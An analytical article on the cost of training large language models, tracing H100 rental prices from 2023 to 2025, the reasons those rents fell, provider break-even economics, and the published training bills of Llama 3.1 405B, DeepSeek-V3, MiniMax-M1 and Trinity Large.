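The cost falls by $93 million, or 79%, from the first row to the last, but the two rows use different kinds of price. A newcomer able to sign a one-year contract in early 2023 would have paid $45 million. Waiting until October 2025 would have saved it $20 million, or 44%.

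One outside figure suggests the lower rows are realistic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. Epoch AI estimates from the model's benchmark scores that training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. For that much compute, the formula gives $51 million at $2 an hour.

In July 2023, Patel and Wong wrote that about 8,192 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in about 55 days, for $21.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The formula gives $29 million at the same rent, even though it assumes a slightly smaller run. The whole difference comes from the chip speed each estimate implies. At Patel and Wong's 10.8 million GPU-hours, each H100 would have to complete about 552 trillion useful operations per second. That is 56% of its 16-bit peak, while the formula assumes 40%. They don't say what utilization or precision they had in mind.

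For 16-bit training in 2023, 56% was optimistic. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports tests in which 128 H100s trained a model of GPT-3's design. The chips reached 34% with Nvidia's January 2024 software and 54% with its December 2024 software. In 8-bit arithmetic, the January software delivered about 584 trillion operations per second, enough to meet Patel and Wong's schedule. Patel and Wong's price was therefore attainable in principle, if 8-bit training worked as well across thousands of chips as across 128.

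Large training runs have usually achieved lower utilization than such tests. Patel and Nishball cite 41% for Meta's 16-bit training of Llama 3 405B, a conventional model, on 16,000 H100s. Utilization would probably have been lower for a mixture-of-experts model like GPT-4. At 34%, the utilization OpenAI reportedly achieved on its A100s, a GPT-4-scale run would take 17.3 million H100-hours. That would cost $53 million at the contract price of early 2023 and $35 million at $2 per hour.

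In the software tests, utilization rose from 34% to 54%. That cuts the GPU-hours for a run by 37%, nearly as much as contract prices fell between early 2023 and October 2025. A newcomer that got both savings in full would have seen its bill fall from $53 million to about $19 million, although few newcomers could expect to match Nvidia's engineers working on Nvidia's own cluster.

A newcomer would need about 6,800 H100s, or 850 servers of eight, to finish a GPT-4-scale run in 90 days at 40% utilization. With Patel and Wong's 8,192 chips, the run would take 75 days. As with the smaller run of 10^24 FLOP, the contract prices apply only if the newcomer can use the chips or rent them out for the rest of the year. A year's contract for 6,800 H100s would have cost about $182 million in early 2023 and about $102 million in October 2025. The usual 25% prepayment would have been about equal to the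 table's price for the entire run.

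## 2024: why H100 rents fell toward $2

A one-year H100 contract cost about $2 an hour by the end of 2024, a third less than in the second half of 2023. Most of the fall in contract rents probably came from a large increase in the number of H100s and of companies renting them out. The best-known explanation is that start-ups were reselling the long, prepaid contracts they had signed during the shortage. These resales did push some prices very low, but they probably had a smaller effect on contract rents.

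### Prices quarter by quarter

The rents below come from SemiAnalysis' price history. The last column applies the middle of each contract range to a GPT-4-scale run.

| Quarter of 2024 | Composite | On demand | One-year contract, typically 25% prepaid | GPT-4-scale run at contract price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.78 | Not given | $2.50–3.10 | $41 million |
| Second | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 | $35 million |
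| Third | $4.44 | $3.45 | $2.15–2.45 | $34 million |
| Fourth | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 | $29 million |

The midpoint of contract rents fell 16% between the first and second quarters, barely moved over the summer, then fell another 13% in the fourth quarter.

Cheah puts the price of an H100 at about $2.85 an hour across several providers at the start of 2024, within SemiAnalysis' contract range. By August, according to Cheah, buyers could get a few days or weeks of H100 time at auction for $1 to $2 an hour. Short rentals normally cost more than contracts, but these cost less because the sellers were selling time that would otherwise have gone unused.

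The evidence for the auction price is thin. Cheah quotes an email from someone who had confirmed several times that servers of eight H100s were available for $8 to $16 an hour, or $1 to $2 per GPU. In Latent.Space's 2025 podcast interview *SF Compute*, a host told Evan Conrad, San Francisco Compute's chief executive, that Cheah's article had quoted Conrad without naming him. The $1–2 range may therefore come largely from one marketplace.

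Auctions of this kind were little help to a newcomer planning a large run, because even with 1,024 H100s a GPT-4-scale run would take about 600 days. Patel and Nishball reported in October 2024 that some venture capital funds rented clusters of 512 or about 1,000 GPUs to start-ups for short periods, well below neocloud prices, in exchange for shares, but these clusters were also too small. The three largest clouds were still charging more than $4 an hour on three-year commitments, according to a reader's comment on Cheah's article at Latent.Space.

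### Many more chips, arriving together

Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products rose from $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024 to $102.3 billion in the following year. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and H200 made up about 80% of this revenue, at an average price per chip of about $30,700 in 2023 and $28,200 in 2024. That implies sales of roughly 1.0 million chips in the first year and 2.9 million in the second. Sales clearly more than doubled, though both figures are probably a little high, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put total sales outside China at 4 million by October 2025.

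Rents fell while customers bought far more chips, so total demand for H100s must have grown, but supply grew faster. The sales figures include chips that companies bought for their own use, so they don't show how many reached the rental market.

Shorter waiting times also suggest that growing supply helped lower rents. UBS estimated that the wait for an H100 had fallen to three or four months by early 2024. The general manager of Dell's Taiwan business later put it at 8–12 weeks and said demand was still extremely high (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*). In July, TrendForce's *Global AI Server Demand Surge Expected to Drive 2024 Market Value* (2024) gave a wait of less than 16 weeks. It attributed this to extra production by TSMC and the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which had greatly eased the shortages in the second quarter. Contract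 rents fell most in that quarter.

Delays elsewhere in the supply chain made the increase more sudden. A cluster also needs network cables, generators and space in a data centre, and in 2023 one or another of these was often missing. Conrad says that when suppliers fixed the shortages, many late clusters opened at about the same time. Customers had also ordered more chips than they needed, hoping to get a reasonable allocation. Conrad calls himself a "vague speculator" on the causes, but his company deals with both the owners of these clusters and their customers.

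SemiAnalysis reached a similar conclusion. In *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) say that rents fell in 2024 because H100 production grew, and kept falling late in the year because buyers turned their attention to Blackwell. They call this a logical decline in the cost of computing and object to the word "collapsing". SemiAnalysis sells price forecasts and says it predicted the fall in April 2024, so it has an interest in making the fall look orderly. But Nvidia's revenue and the waiting times TrendForce reported support the same explanation.

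A cut in the price of the chip may have contributed to the last drop in rents. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate from September 2024 that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000–23,000 after a recent reduction. Providers who bought at that price could charge less and still make a profit.

### Competition among neoclouds

In 2023 the large cloud companies accounted for about 65% of demand for high-end AI servers, because Nvidia served them first. TrendForce expected other buyers' share to rise to 50% in 2024 as the shortage eased, according to a forecast reprinted by TechPowerUp. These buyers included smaller data centres, governments and customers of server makers such as Dell.

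Many of the new owners planned to rent out their chips. In October 2024, Patel and Nishball were tracking a couple of dozen small neoclouds, most of which had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or had not yet installed any. By March 2025, Patel and colleagues had counted more than 100 GPU clouds of all sizes, competing for mostly the same customers.

Neoclouds had little to compete on except price. Conrad contrasts their customers with a company that runs an ordinary website, which gains nothing from processors beyond the number it needs. A company training a model wants as many GPU-hours as its fixed budget will buy, so it will change provider for a 10% saving. Some neoclouds had hoped to charge about $5 an hour for chips that cost them $1.50, recover their money before rents fell, and keep customers with good software. According to Conrad, this failed because customers cared too little about the software.

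But much of the neoclouds' capacity never reached the open market. Microsoft alone was spending about $200 million a month on GPUs from neoclouds in October 2024, according to Patel and Nishball. At $2.30 an hour, that would pay for roughly 119,000 H100s running around the clock. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, got 77% of its revenue from two customers. Competition was probably fiercest among the small providers, which had no such contracts.

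### Reselling prepaid time

A start-up that has signed a three-year contract at $4 an hour owes that money whether or not it uses the chips. Subletting them at $1.50 cuts its loss from $4 an hour to $2.50, so almost any offer is worth taking. Cheah says resellers typically had 8–64 underused servers, or 64–512 H100s, and preferred to undercut the main providers rather than risk finding no customer.

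San Francisco Compute began as such a reseller. Its founders needed a cluster for only one month, to train an audio model, but had to sign for a year, so they sublet the other eleven months. Conrad recalls that the company owed about $500,000 every 30 days and had about that much in the bank, so one month without customers would have bankrupted it. It later built a marketplace where prices drop until nearly every working chip is rented.

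In early 2024, The Information reported that companies were reselling H100s or reducing their orders, which is some independent evidence of resale. Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them* and TrendForce (2024) both repeat that report, so they don't add separate evidence. The companies were reselling chips they had bought, not rented. Tom's Hardware adds that developers of large language models were still struggling to get enough chips.

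Nobody has published an estimate of how much H100 time came from resellers. Resale explains the $1–2 auctions well, since a seller whose costs are already paid has no reason to hold out for more. It explains the fall in one-year contract prices less well. A customer who needed thousands of connected chips for months couldn't assemble them from other companies' spare weeks, although a small customer might have used resold time instead of signing a contract.

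### Did demand for training clusters fall?

Cheah also argues that fewer companies wanted to train models from scratch. By 2024 they could download capable open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Cheah estimates that adapting one of these to a particular task, called fine-tuning, takes at most four servers and usually one, while training even a fairly small language model takes at least 16. Investors lost interest in start-ups that would have to compete with free models.

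According to Cheah, fewer than 50 teams worldwide might want 16 or more H100 servers for training at any one time, while more than 50 clusters of that size existed. He doesn't explain how he got either number, and comparing them is weak evidence of a surplus because one large laboratory could fill dozens of such clusters.

Cheah has a commercial interest in this argument. His company, Featherless.AI, benefits when customers choose open models, and because it rents its GPUs instead of buying them, it also benefits when rents are low. Cheah regularly buys GPU time, so he is knowledgeable about small rentals but not necessarily about large contracts.

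Some of Conrad's observations fit the theory. Drug and biology companies, for example, rented thousands of H100s to train models but needed few chips to run them afterwards. Conrad also estimates that open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, needed only about ten H100 servers. If that is typical, running open models replaced little of the demand that small developers had withdrawn. But Conrad denies that overall demand fell. The timing also counts against Cheah's theory, since contract rents dropped most between the first and second quarters, before Meta released its largest Llama 3 model in July. The shift to fine-tuning probably hurt providers of small training clusters, but it probably wasn't the main reason rents fell.

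Cheah also proposes that rents fell because the largest developers stopped renting. Meta, xAI and, through Microsoft, OpenAI were building their own billion-dollar clusters because the existing ones had become too small. A large customer that leaves a rented cluster frees chips for other renters, but it also buys new chips that a neocloud might have bought, so the effect on rents could go either way. Microsoft was also still renting on a huge scale, at $200 million a month, and Patel and Nishball reported that some of the largest neoclouds planned to install hundreds of thousands of Blackwell chips for OpenAI.

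Cheaper chips may also have reduced demand for the H100. Cheah says Nvidia's L40S offered a third of the H100's performance at a fifth of the price, or about two-thirds more performance per dollar. Chips from AMD and Intel cost less than the H100, and GPUs left over from cryptocurrency mining could run small models very cheaply. These chips were alternatives for running or fine-tuning models, but the L40S works poorly when training spreads across many servers, and AMD's and Intel's chips had no track record in large clusters.

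Market data suggest that competition from other chips had only a small effect on H100 rents. TrendForce expected AMD to supply only about 8% of the GPU servers sold for AI in 2024, and Nvidia nearly 90%. Nvidia's own cheaper chips also competed with the H100, but their sales were probably modest. Epoch AI cites a forecast of $2–3 billion in 2023 sales for the L40, a close relative of the L40S. That is 5–8% of Nvidia's AI computing revenue in the financial year that covered most of 2023.

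### China's idle data centres

China also had a surplus. A March 2025 MIT Technology Review investigation by Caiwei Chen cited Chinese news reports that up to 80% of the country's newly built AI data-centre capacity was unused, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). TechSpot reports from the same investigation that the monthly rent for a server of eight H100s had dropped from 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or from about $4.30 to $1.80 per GPU-hour.

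Those prices look much like the American ones. Speculative building played a part in both countries, but the Chinese projects had other problems too. EMARKETER notes that developers put many centres in remote areas with cheap electricity, too far from the cities whose AI companies needed fast responses. Local officials wanted prestigious projects, and some operators were only after subsidised power or state-backed loans.

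The two markets were also largely separate. US export rules barred Nvidia from selling the H100 in China, so Nvidia could legally sell only slower versions there, and the H100s in the country had come through unofficial channels. American start-ups were unlikely to rent smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia, so Chinese rents could be lower than American ones, as the Financial Times found in 2024. According to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, a server of eight A100s cost about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States.

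The surplus in China may have affected prices elsewhere by reducing demand for smuggled chips. One reader of Cheah's article wrote that the profit margin on getting an H100 into China had fallen from 15% to 1% within a year. But there is no sign that this trade was large compared with Nvidia's sales, so China is better seen as a parallel case than as a cause of the fall in American rents.

### What a provider needed to charge

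Cheah modelled the return on a new H100 bought in August 2024. He assumed that the chip would cost $50,000 to set up, last five years and always be rented, with the rent gradually falling to half its starting rate. In this model, a starting rent of $4.50 an hour returns more than 20% a year. A starting rent of $2.85 returns barely more than 10%, the figure Cheah used for the stock market's return. Below $1.65, the owner loses money.

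The $1.65 threshold is easy to reproduce. If the rent falls in a straight line, it averages 75% of the starting rate, so each $1 of starting hourly rent brings in $32,850 over five years. An H100 uses nearly a kilowatt, which at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour costs up to about $4,400 over the same period. Covering that and the $50,000 requires a starting rent of about $1.65 an hour.

The $2.85 threshold is less reliable because Cheah's model seems to assume that all the income arrives at the end of the fifth year. At that rent, the chip returns about 1.8 times its cost after electricity, which is 12% a year on this assumption. The same method gives 23% at $4.50, and both results match Cheah's. But customers pay throughout the five years, and the early years bring in the most. Counting each year's income at the end of that year raises the return at $2.85 to about 26%, and a 10% return would need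 a rent of only about $2.10.

Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It assumes the chip is never idle and leaves out the cost of data-centre space, which a reader asked about. Cheah also admitted to a spreadsheet error in the electricity cost, which he said made little difference, and accepted that 10% might be too high a benchmark.

Patel and Nishball's October 2024 analysis gives lower set-up costs. A server of eight H100s in a cluster built to Nvidia's reference design cost about $318,000, or $39,750 per chip, including its share of the networking but not storage. Less memory, cheaper switches and other savings cut this to $283,000, or $35,375 per chip. In December 2023, Patel and Nishball had estimated power, cooling and space at the equivalent of $0.32 per GPU-hour.

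The table combines these costs with Cheah's assumptions about the chip's life and falling rent. It counts income at the end of each year.

| Set-up cost per H100 | Starting rent needed to break even | For 10% a year | For 10% a year, with the chip idle 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (Cheah) | $1.95 | $2.37 | $2.97 |
| $39,750 (Nvidia's reference design) | $1.64 | $1.97 | $2.47 |
| $35,375 (Patel and Nishball's cheaper design) | $1.50 | $1.80 | $2.25 |

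At the late-2024 contract price of $2.00 an hour, a provider with a cheap, fully rented cluster could still earn 10%. One that had paid $50,000 per chip would barely break even, and none of the three clusters would earn 10% if a fifth of its hours went unrented. Staff and storage would add to the costs. Cheah similarly warned that new clusters risked losing money below $2.25 an hour and might not find enough customers at $3.

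All of these thresholds depend heavily on future rents. Cheah assumed that rents would halve over five years, a much slower decline than the 29% fall in the midpoint of contract prices between the first and fourth quarters of 2024. If rents kept falling by 30% a year, even the cheapest cluster in the table would need a starting rent of about $2.40 to break even.

### Why rents could fall below full cost

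Once a provider has bought and installed its chips, the money is spent whether or not they are used, so renting them out is worthwhile at any price above the cost of running them. At $1 an hour, an owner who pays $0.32 for power, cooling and space still has $0.68 to put toward the purchase. If the lease on the space is already fixed, switching the chip off saves only about $0.10 an hour in electricity.

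Low rents can make an indebted owner default, but that doesn't necessarily take its chips off the market. The provider in Patel and Nishball's 2023 example needed about $1.20 an hour to cover its capital costs alone, so it couldn't keep up its payments at a rent of $1. But a lender that seized the chips would also have to choose between renting them out cheaply and earning nothing.

Low rents reduce supply by discouraging new purchases, but with a delay, because a cluster takes at least six months to go from plan to opening. When a reader asked in October 2024 why demand for new chips was still so strong, Cheah pointed to this delay. He knew of H100 clusters that companies were still pitching to investors, financing and building, even though one-year contracts would sell for about $2 an hour that quarter.

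## Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3: published training bills at $2 an hour

The cost of two large 2024 training runs can be calculated from their developers' own figures, whereas estimates for GPT-4 depend on leaks and guesses. Meta published the GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B in July, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published those for DeepSeek-V3 in December. A one-year H100 contract cost about $2 per GPU-hour in December, and at that price Meta's run comes to about $62 million and DeepSeek's to $5.6 million. Both models scored at least as well as GPT-4 on many common tests. Nearly all of the elevenfold difference in cost comes from the greater amount of arithmetic in Meta's run, because each GPU-hour did almost the same amount of work in both runs.

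### Llama 3.1 405B and the 40% assumption

Llama 3.1 405B is a conventional model that uses all 405 billion of its parameters to process every token. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about six operations per parameter per token. That is about 1.8 times the estimate for GPT-4. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s in its own data centre. The model card for Llama 3.1, reproduced in Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* and Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives the 405B model's training time as 30.84 million H100-hours.

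Each GPU-hour therefore completed about 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP, compared with the 1.42 × 10^18 the standard formula assumes. At the formula's rate, training would take 26.7 million GPU-hours and cost $53 million at $2 an hour. Meta used 16% more GPU-hours, which brings the cost to $62 million. On this calculation, its average utilization was 35%, below the formula's 40%.

Meta reports higher utilization, between 38% and 43% depending on the stage of training, and 41% for the main set-up on 16,384 chips. Part of the difference arises because the rule of six operations per parameter per token leaves out the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another. Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one sequence in its benchmark of the same model. If that sequence has 8,192 tokens, as in Nvidia's worked example, the count is 9% higher than the rule gives. Adding 9% to Meta's total operations raises the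 average utilization to about 38%. The rest of the difference is probably lost time. Meta says that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, and if the share was 92%, 41% utilization during that time would average 38% overall.

An estimate that starts from parameters and tokens is slightly safer if it assumes 35% utilization rather than 40%, even for a team as experienced as Meta's. The lower figure would raise the price of a GPT-4-scale run at $2 an hour from $29 million to $34 million.

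The formula is much less accurate for the two smaller Llama 3.1 models. Meta reports 7.0 million GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for the 8-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Those figures imply utilization of roughly 25% and 14%. All three models together took 39.3 million GPU-hours, or $79 million at $2 an hour.

Meta owned its chips, so the $62 million is what a renter would have paid at $2 an hour. A renter would probably have paid more at the time, because one-year contracts averaged about $2.35 an hour in the second quarter of 2024, just before Meta released the model. At that rate, the bill would have been $72 million. The run needed 16,384 chips for at least 78 days, and renting that many for a full year at $2 an hour would have cost $287 million.

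### An interruption every three hours

Meta reported that the training run stopped 466 times over one 54-day period, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update software on the machines. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused more than half of the unexpected stops.

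One failure can stop all 16,384 H100s, which costs about $33,000 an hour at $2 per GPU. Meta reduced these losses by shortening restarts and automating fault diagnosis, and its engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. If the remaining losses reached 10%, the most Meta's figure allows, they would account for 3.1 million GPU-hours, or $6.2 million.

At this scale, throughput also varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips ran more slowly in the midday heat. A single slow GPU could hold up thousands of others without producing an error, and Meta wrote its own tools to find slow GPUs. A newcomer would have to rent from a provider that already has such tools, build them, or accept a lower productive share. Reflection AI's 77% in 2026 suggests how much lower that share can be.

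### DeepSeek-V3's bill, stage by stage

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU-hours for each stage of training and calculates the cost at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
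|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training makes up 96% of DeepSeek-V3's bill. It ran on 2,048 H800s and took 3.7 days per trillion tokens, or about 54 days in all. DeepSeek says it never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model to recover from a training problem.

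That rent was realistic for late 2024, but DeepSeek describes the cluster as its own, so it didn't actually pay anyone the $5.576 million. Renting 2,048 chips for a full year at that rate would have cost a newcomer $36 million.

DeepSeek states that the total covers only the official training of DeepSeek-V3 and excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments on the model's design, training methods and data. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of DeepSeek's R1 series, which was trained to reason at length. DeepSeek used R1 outputs in post-training to improve V3's reasoning, which helps explain why post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours.

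### The dispute over DeepSeek's spending

Many readers doubted that a model this good could cost so little to train. They had two kinds of doubt, and the evidence is much stronger on one than on the other.

Some people questioned the GPU-hours themselves, which are easy to check against the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. At six operations per used parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing by the pre-training hours gives 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, within 1% of Meta's rate. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* makes a similar calculation and concludes that the reported hours are "if anything high" for such a model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict 2.5 million GPU-hours.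 Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed a rent of about $1.16 an hour.

These checks show that the published run required a plausible level of efficiency. DeepSeek's figures imply 343 trillion operations per second per chip, slightly less than the 368 trillion that Nvidia's engineers reached with the same design on H100s. The checks could not detect a false token count or a failed first attempt.

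The other criticism is that $5.6 million is a poor guide to DeepSeek's total costs. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that the company had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s and had also ordered many H20s, another chip for the Chinese market. It puts total server spending at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating the servers at $944 million. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it, and the two used them for financial trading, research and running models as well as for training.

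These estimates are hard to check, and not all of them are about DeepSeek-V3. A total of $1.6 billion for 20,000 chips would be $80,000 each, well above the $35,000–50,000 it cost to set up an H100 in the United States, so the total probably includes the H20s on order. Even 20,000 chips provide about 175 million GPU-hours a year, of which the published run used 1.6%.

Both sides can therefore be right, because the run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours and the company had access to hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's chief executive said money had never been the company's problem, but bans on chip exports were. DeepSeek's $5.6 million should be compared with the cost of another final run, such as Meta's $62 million, rather than with an American laboratory's whole budget, as press coverage often did. Nobody outside the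 company knows how much computing went into experiments and failed attempts, but if they were in the usual proportion to the final run, DeepSeek's computing bill for the model would have been about $12 million.

### What smaller developers' bills include

Later announcements by smaller developers have caused similar confusion. The Chinese company MiniMax reported in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that it had trained a reasoning model in three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours at $2.07 an hour, a realistic price. But the $534,700 covers only reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model attempts problems and receives rewards for good answers.

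MiniMax started from a model it already had, which uses 45.9 billion of its 456 billion parameters for each token, and trained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens before the reinforcement learning. By the standard formula, this training took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or $2.9 million at $2 an hour. MiniMax's headline figure includes only the reinforcement learning. The additional training before it probably cost about five times as much, and the original model would have cost even more.

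The $534,700 figure is still useful to a newcomer willing to build on someone else's model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, describes adapting an open model as far cheaper than training one from scratch. Whoever adapts the model keeps control of the resulting parameters, but often can't see exactly what went into the original.

Arcee AI, a San Francisco company with 30 employees, published a broader bill for Trinity Large, a model it trained from scratch. The model has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 B300s, which are Blackwell-generation chips. Pre-training took 33 days and the whole project cost $20 million, according to notes on Arcee's announcement by the computing specialist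 Glenn Lockwood. This covered four models over six months, including computing, salaries, data, storage and operations.

VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking* instead attributes the $20 million to the single 33-day run. That run took about 1.6 million GPU-hours, so the price would have been more than $12 per GPU-hour. Arcee's own breakdown is more plausible. At an illustrative $4 per GPU-hour, the final run would have cost $6.5 million, about a third of the total.

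That run used a modest 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, counting six operations per active parameter per token. By the standard formula, that much compute would cost $1.9 million on H100s at $2 an hour. Arcee's newer B300s did less work per hour than the formula assumes for an H100. Each averaged about 227 trillion operations per second over the 33 days, roughly 10% of its peak if it is as fast as the GB300s that Reflection AI used.

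Sirovatka and colleagues describe several problems that would have slowed the run, which was among the first large ones on B300s. The chips had recurring faults, which new firmware later reduced. Some versions of the training software did not fully support the B300, and later versions ran more slowly on it. Earlier attempts at Trinity Large had become unstable, so the team changed how the model assigns tokens to its experts. Arcee's $20 million presumably includes those attempts, which a bill like DeepSeek's would leave out.

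VentureBeat puts Arcee's total funding at slightly under $50 million, so the project cost more than 40% of what the company had raised. The resulting model was trained with about a sixteenth of GPT-4's estimated compute.

### A GPT-4-level model no longer needs a GPT-4-scale run

A GPT-4-level model is about as capable as the original GPT-4, regardless of its training compute. In 2023, training one required a GPT-4-scale run, but by the end of 2024 it no longer did. The table compares training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects. The first two scores come from Meta, the third from DeepSeek and the last from Arcee AI's *Trinity Large Preview*.

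| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Parameters used per token | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate for the original) | 277 billion (reported) | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 405 billion | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 37 billion | 75.9 |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13 billion | 75.2 |

DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 by 11 points with less than a sixth of the compute, and Trinity Large beat GPT-4 by 10 points with about 6% of the compute. The slight differences in how developers run such tests are too small to explain a ten-point gap. One test can't establish that two models are equally capable, but DeepSeek-V3 also scored well above GPT-4 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

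Most of the saving in arithmetic comes from sparsity, meaning that the model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 needed less arithmetic than GPT-4 because each token passed through 37 billion parameters instead of a reported 277 billion. It trained on slightly more text, 14.8 trillion tokens compared with GPT-4's reported 13 trillion. GPT-4 reportedly used about 15% of its parameters for each token, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 3% for Trinity Large. If DeepSeek-V3 had used all its parameters for every token, its training would have taken 18 times as much arithmetic.

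Sparse models are harder to train. Meta chose a conventional design for Llama 3 because it expected training to be more stable. DeepSeek had already tested its approach on an earlier model, and it wrote special software that let chips keep computing while they passed tokens to one another. Even so, it got no more computation out of each GPU-hour than Meta did.

DeepSeek trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic and Meta in 16-bit, yet both got the same amount of work from each GPU-hour. This is the best evidence of what 8-bit arithmetic contributed. The faster arithmetic seems to have made up for the inefficiency of training a sparse model with slower connections between GPUs. If 8-bit training was 1.2 times as fast, as in Nvidia's tests on newer chips, it saved DeepSeek about 0.5 million GPU-hours, or $1.1 million.

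Better data and methods explain how a model that does so much less arithmetic can be as capable, though their separate effects are hard to measure. Meta attributes Llama 3's improvement over its predecessor mainly to better and more varied data and to greater scale, since the design had barely changed. Llama 3's tokens also held 24% more English characters than its predecessor's, so the same arithmetic covered more text. Arcee's data supplier, DatologyAI, produced more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it by having models rewrite good web pages in other forms. Arcee also used Muon, a newer method of adjusting the parameters that lets a model learn more from each token than the usual method does.

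Some of these gains depend on computation that the final bill excludes, such as running models to write synthetic text or to generate the R1 answers that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. A newcomer can get some of this work free through open models and published methods, but would have to reproduce the rest or, as Arcee did, pay a supplier for it.

Matching GPT-4 is also a much less valuable goal than it was. Llama 3.1 405B ranked second among the 67 models that Epoch AI was tracking when Meta released it. It has since fallen to 169th of 248 on the institute's capabilities index, scoring 128 against the leader's 173, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*.

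### Cheaper rent and less computation

With the published bills, we can separate the effect of falling rental prices from the effect of using less computation. The table shows the cost of a GPT-4-scale run and of DeepSeek-V3's published GPU-hours, both at the one-year contract rate of early 2023 and at the $2 an hour of late 2024.

| | GPU-hours | At $3.05 an hour | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
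| GPT-4-scale run at 40% utilization | 14.7 million | $45.0 million | $29.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | $8.5 million | $5.6 million |

The cost falls by a factor of eight from the top left of the table to the bottom right. Cheaper rent contributes a factor of 1.5 and fewer GPU-hours a factor of 5.3. The amount of arithmetic fell by a factor of 6.4, but GPU-hours fell less because DeepSeek completed less arithmetic per GPU-hour than the formula assumes.

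The reduction in computation saves more than the fall in rents, but the size of each saving depends on which change comes first. A developer that planned a GPT-4-scale run in early 2023 and waited for rents to fall would have saved $15.5 million, and switching to DeepSeek's methods would then have saved another $23.9 million. If those methods had been available in early 2023, they would have saved $36.5 million, and the later fall in rents would have saved another $2.9 million.

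DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours would have cost $22 million at the reported 2023 peak price of $8 an hour. That is still less than the $25 million a GPT-4-scale run would have cost at the lowest contract price of October 2025.

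## 2025: Blackwell chips arrive and H100 rents reach their low

The price of a one-year H100 contract fell from about $2 an hour at the end of 2024 to a low of $1.70 in October 2025. Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips reached the rental market that year and may have contributed to the decline, but more than three-quarters of the fall in contract prices since early 2023 came before Blackwell shipped in volume.

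### Prices through the year

The table continues SemiAnalysis' price history, with a GPT-4-scale run again costed at the middle of each contract range.

| 2025 | Composite | On demand | One-year contract, typically 25% prepaid | GPT-4-scale run at contract price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $3.60 | $2.70–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 | $29 million |
| Second quarter | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 | $29 million |
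| July | $2.79 | $2.25–3.00 | $1.70–2.00 | $27 million |
| August and September | $2.90 | $2.00–3.00 | $1.50–2.00 | $26 million |
| October | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 | $25 million |
| November | $2.80 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–2.00 | $25 million |
| December | $2.81 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–2.00 | $25 million |

Contract rents held steady for the first half of the year, then fell between July and October. The midpoint fell 13% from the first quarter to the low, less than half the drop during 2024. Demand for DeepSeek's models may have kept rents up early in the year. In March, Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's launch had briefly steadied H200 rents and even raised them.

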